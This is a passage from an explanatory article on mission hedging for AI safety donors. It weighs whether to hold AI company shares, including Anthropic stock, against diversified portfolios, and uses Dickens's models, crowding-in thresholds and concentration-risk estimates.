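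The more crowding in there is, the more confident a donor must be that AI progress will be fast. If a dollar does half as much good in the fast world as in the slow one, the AI asset is better only if the donor puts the chance of fast progress above 33%. That threshold rises to 71% if the dollar does a tenth as much good, and to 91% if it does a fortieth as much. A donor may reasonably think that investors are too sceptical about AI without being that confident of fast progress.

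In Dickens's model, with a correlation of 0.2 and 10% volatility in AI progress, hedging alone does not justify buying AI shares. But beating the stock market by one percentage point a year is enough for them to do better than the leveraged world portfolio. They would have to beat the market by 10 points to do better than the portfolio he expected to earn more.

### Why donors get different answers

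A small donor can treat the value of a dollar as fixed within each world. If expected returns are equal, the test favours putting everything into the AI asset when a dollar is three times as valuable in the fast world, and holding none of it when a dollar is less valuable there.

A very large donor can't treat the value of an extra dollar as fixed. Suppose a single donor provides all the money for AI safety, with an exponent of 1. If the fast world's opportunities are three times as good, the best mix is about half AI asset and half broad fund. With more of the AI asset, the donor would have so much money in the fast world that the last dollar there would do less good than an extra dollar in the slow one. If opportunities are equally good in both worlds, the donor should hold none of the AI asset.

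If this donor starts with everything in AI shares, as many Anthropic founders and employees nearly do, the same calculation implies selling about half, even though its assumption about opportunities favors hedging. Similarly, under Dickens's framework, someone with a large existing holding should put the next dollar they get from selling shares into a diversified portfolio, not into a hedge.

Holding shares in only one company adds a further risk. *Most donors get risk wrong* observes that many people with AI shares give only to rigorously tested charities while keeping their wealth in one stock. It recommends taking less risk with the wealth and more with the grants.

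A company's success is also different from progress in AI as a whole. A 2026 forum post argues that AI safety donors own too much Anthropic stock, partly because if Anthropic does well, they will all be richer and each dollar will be worth less. Anthropic's success could help donors who want access to its best models, but the company might also do more of the safety work they would have funded. If an AI company with weaker safety practices took the lead, safety money might be more useful, but Anthropic's shares would probably do badly. Shares in a rival would be a better hedge against that outcome.

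Small donors should therefore look at what the rest of the field owns. An estimate published after FTX collapsed valued the hedging benefit of AI shares for an AI safety donor at about 1% a year. It put the cost of holding the same concentrated risks as other donors at about 10% a year (range 2–24%), for a risky asset that made up 30% of all the money in effective altruism. The figures are illustrative, but a donor who copies everyone else's holdings could lose more than hedging would gain.

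Whether a donor can borrow also matters, and Dickens's two analyses reach different conclusions about donors who can't. In the earlier framework, they should usually hold no hedge, because it has no expected return and takes up money that could earn one. In the 2022 post, AI shares have the same expected return as American shares in general, and these donors should probably buy some. The conclusions differ because the earlier framework's hedge combines AI shares with a bet against the market, while the 2022 post's hedge is AI shares alone.

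A donor who might later switch to another cause has less reason to hedge. Roth Tran told the American Economic Association (2019) that mission hedging is "a specific strategy for specific foundations", such as those that exist only to fight climate change. A donor who would move to global health once AI safety had enough money doesn't need AI shares to do well when safety money is most useful. If AI shares rose sharply and safety groups had all the money they could use, this donor could spend the gains on health, so crowding in would reduce the value of those gains less.
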